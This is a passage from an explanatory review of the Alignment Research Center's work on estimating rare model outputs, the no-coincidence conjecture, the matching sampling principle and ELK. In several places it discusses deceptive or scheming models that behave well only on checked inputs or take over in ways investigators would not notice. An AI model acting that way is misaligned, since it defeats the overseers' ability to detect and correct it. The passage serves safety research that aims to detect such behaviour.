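Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They generated short random inputs of eight types, including hexadecimal strings, pieces of Python code and English words. For each type, the methods estimated how often a model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens for each model and input type, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually miss the target entirely.

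Two of the methods use importance sampling. They replace the original distribution of inputs, p, with another, q, that favours inputs likely to produce the target. To correct for this, they count each success on an input x as p(x)/q(x). If x is 1,000 times as common under q as under p, a success on x counts as 1/1,000. One method chooses each input token separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. The other takes a long random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and can find such combinations.

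The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. On ordinary inputs, the simpler one measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score, then fits a bell curve to these gaps. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final internal state on n inputs and splits each state into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then applies the presumption of independence from ARC's 2022 work, treating the parts as independent so that any a could occur with any b. Combining them this way turns n real states into n² artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. The estimate is the share of these artificial states that would produce the target.

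Wu and Hilton scored the methods by the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

penalty = r − ln r − 1.

The penalty is 0 for a correct estimate, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and about 1.4 for one ten times too high, so the score penalizes methods more for understating a danger than for overstating it by the same factor.

All four methods beat plain sampling, though the bell-curve method barely did. Both kinds of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Of the two, choosing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens.

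The comparison was easier than a real safety test would be. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other target tokens, and developers would have no such figures for a catastrophe. The targets were also single tokens, whereas a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions. In addition, the smallest known probabilities are imprecise, since a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

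The ranking was unfavourable to ARC's approach, because the method based on independence did worse than methods that search for bad inputs. But searching has a limit that extrapolation may avoid. If a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling fails. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already use. A good estimate that didn't require finding bad inputs would give them a new way to make failures rarer.

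Other researchers have kept working on the language-model version of the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different scoring rule and a method that divides a rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. For example, nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had noted that an earlier method of this type, developed for image models, still has to find inputs that produce the event. ARC's team moved on to simpler networks with random weights, as Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

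### Whether an explanation always exists

ARC's approach can work only if something about a network's structure accounts for its behaviour. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. In 2023, ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, which Neyman presents in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

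The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the claim that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the probability that none of them does would be about

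(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit for which P(C) is true therefore almost certainly has special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

- whenever P(C) is true, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;

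- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

Polynomial means that the time or length grows at most like a fixed power of the circuit's size. If the second condition covered all circuits for which P(C) is false, V would be checking ordinary proofs, and the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP, an open claim that whenever a "yes" answer to a type of question has a short proof, a "no" answer has one too. The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker and lets V accept a good argument for something false.

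Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. For such a circuit, the probability that P(C) is true rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit for which P(C) is true, so pointing out the untouched bits should be enough to make it accept, even though P(C) is false for most circuits of this kind. The conjecture alone would therefore not let developers infer that a model is safe from an explanation of its good behaviour. Developers would also have to find the advice, since the conjecture guarantees only that it exists.

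ARC called its belief in the conjecture at least partly "load-bearing" for its whole agenda, though it had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while. Neyman wrote that a disproof might lead ARC to stop believing that neural networks can be explained in its sense. He suspects that the conjecture is true but cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, so a proof is unlikely. The conjecture as stated could also be wrong in some uninteresting way. ARC had already abandoned an earlier version about circuits that always output 1, partly because V could satisfy it by trying a few random inputs, without needing an explanation.

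Others have looked for settings closer to machine learning. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and Aaronson proved that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. They proposed these networks as a promising setting for studying the conjecture. The result helps describe what a network without special structure looks like, but it doesn't show that every surprising network has a short explanation.

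### Facts that a model can't explain

Some of what a language model learns comes from the world and has no explanation inside the model, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, returns to this difficulty several times in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). If developers accept the "Obama" pattern as a brute fact, they need a reason not to accept "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" as one too. The second pattern might result from deception, which they want an explanation to reveal.

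Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could decide which parts of a model's behaviour deserve space in an explanation of limited size. One commenter suggested training the explanation in a way that mirrors the model's training, so that it accepts as brute facts only what the model had to memorize. A deceptive model reasons its way to deception, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning. The reply was that ordinary training finds useful patterns but doesn't reliably avoid scheming. The search for explanations would be harder, because it would have to uncover scheming reliably while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to the model's performance.

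Matolcsi warned that he might be misrepresenting parts of the plan because he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw it. But he recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that outsiders usually took only minutes to reach basic questions he couldn't answer, such as what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument is. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* eventually agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The same researcher worried that very small probabilities would be "lost in the noise" of an estimate.

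In 2026, Christiano said that ARC now wanted to explain everything in a purely computational system. It had previously been willing to leave some facts about a model's computation unexplained, such as a queen being worth nine pawns to a chess program. Under the new goal, ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a series of games.

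Brute facts can then come only from the outside data, and ARC would look for the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not adopt it. Christiano also no longer thought an explanation had to choose which behaviours to cover. He thought it could be about as large as the model, capture all the structure the model had learned, and leave the remaining unstructured details to extra computing time.

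These answers are better than those ARC had given in 2025 because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. They also require ARC to explain much more, and Christiano acknowledged that they move the difficulty to an earlier stage. ARC had not tested whether it could separate facts about the data from facts about how the model works, and planned to do so once it could explain networks in simpler settings.

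### Matching the accuracy of sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a way to measure its progress, which Neyman calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an estimator with a good enough explanation of a network should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

Let M be a type of network and θ its weights. The network receives a context c, which chooses the question, and a random input x. An estimator G receives θ, c, an explanation π and a number ε that sets how accurate it has to be. The principle states that for every type of network there is a G, and for every θ there is a π at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every ε:

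1. G takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.

2. Its average squared error over random contexts satisfies

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

3. G is "mechanistic".

The right-hand side of the inequality is the error of plain sampling with 1/ε² samples, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. If G had to answer only one question, π could simply contain the answer. The contexts prevent this because π is too short to list the answers for all of them.

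ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, G must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes n bits, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and G then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, unless π included a reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This rule is meant to stop a deceptive model from earning trust by behaving well on the inputs that are checked.

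To illustrate why matching sampling might be possible, Neyman considers a circuit that should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because several parts of the circuit share an input, π can include that fact. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1, π only needs to specify which bits matter, and G can check all the combinations.

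Because an explanation has to be found before it can be used, Neyman also states a "train and explain" version. A second algorithm follows the network's training and builds π along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the total computation, which is well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2018 was almost hopeless.

### Networks with random weights

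ARC began with problems that have no learned structure and so need no explanation. One was to estimate what fraction of directions in space lie on the positive side of every plane in a randomly chosen set. ARC found a mechanistic method that competes with sampling, and extended it to several other problems about random mathematical objects.

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running it at all. It is a refined form of cumulant propagation, the algorithm from the 2022 paper. For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the running times for the same accuracy grow like

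n²/ε² for sampling, and n/ε² for ARC's method.

The advantage therefore grows with the network's width. ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

ARC's method did even better on rare outputs. With about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. Sampling would almost always miss outputs that rare. If N were a million, the probability would be one in 100 million. This is the best evidence so far that ARC's approach can do what its safety plan requires, but it covers only untrained networks.

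In practice, the algorithms often ran slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized them for the hardware. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites the public to improve them on networks with eight hidden layers, and acknowledges that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC also used its estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

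### Networks that have learned something

ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so if ARC could update its estimates after each step of training, it would have good estimates for the trained network. It doesn't yet know how to do this. Its method assumes that a few simple statistics capture most of what happens in each layer, but training can make much more complicated relationships important. ARC would need an explanation that identifies which relationships the estimator should track.

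By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on a very simple trained network with a very wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained. ARC believed it could learn the necessary explanation during training, but using that explanation requires summing an infinite series. Summing it by brute force is fast enough only if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. ARC was still looking for a faster method for networks whose hidden layers are large but not enormous.

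Small trained networks have also proved hard to understand by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while large language models have billions or trillions. The largest model that ARC believed it more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 but failed to understand it fully.

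In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano said that ARC could not yet give the exhaustive explanation it wants for even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Another commenter claimed to have computed the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but had kept the code private, so readers couldn't check the claim.

ARC's Mike Winer gives a similar assessment in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Speaking for himself, he says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a model and using it to improve an estimate. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

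Winer also explains why ARC wants to watch networks during training. In the ELK contest, ARC had used indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works, to defeat other people's proposals. The technique is also a problem for ARC's own plan, because if a model's weights could hide its algorithm this well, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to record structure as it enters the weights. The plan then depends on important structure arriving through training that ARC can observe, and Soares questioned a similar assumption in 2022.

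### Worst-case guarantees and ELK in 2026

ARC still designs its methods for the worst case. The main form of the matching sampling principle covers every setting of a network's weights, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary, lists the worst case as ARC's target. In 2026 Christiano still intended to check any algorithm against a model that is trying to get a low loss for bad reasons, including one that plans to take over.

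But the guarantees ARC is working towards are weaker than that suggests. The principle limits the average error over contexts, and the "train and explain" version also averages over the randomness in training, so a few training runs could still produce large errors. Neyman also no longer requires the estimator to check that an explanation is accurate. In 2022 Christiano relied on that check to make it safer to search for explanations with an untrustworthy process. Neyman thinks the check is unnecessary if the algorithm that writes the explanation has followed the whole training process, so more now depends on that algorithm working as intended.

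Christiano still accepted, as he had in his reply to Soares, that an aligned AI might build a misaligned one, a possibility ARC's methods would not rule out.

ELK is no longer ARC's immediate goal. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* presented heuristic arguments as a plan for solving ELK. ARC expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a new case fits one. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), eregis described an agenda that had shifted from ELK to the matching sampling principle. Winer wrote in 2026 that mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposed route to ELK, was mostly "on the back burner". He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

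The problem behind ELK remains. Christiano suggested that developers could use an estimator to find the probability that an investigation would uncover something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can do so in a way the investigators would never notice. To handle that case, developers would again have to refer to what is really happening, not just what people would observe. Christiano planned to return to this problem after ARC could explain computations and then observable events. He had some ideas about how to refer to the diamond itself, but called them "far from a complete story".

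In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides ARC's research programme into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, and he puts this at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.
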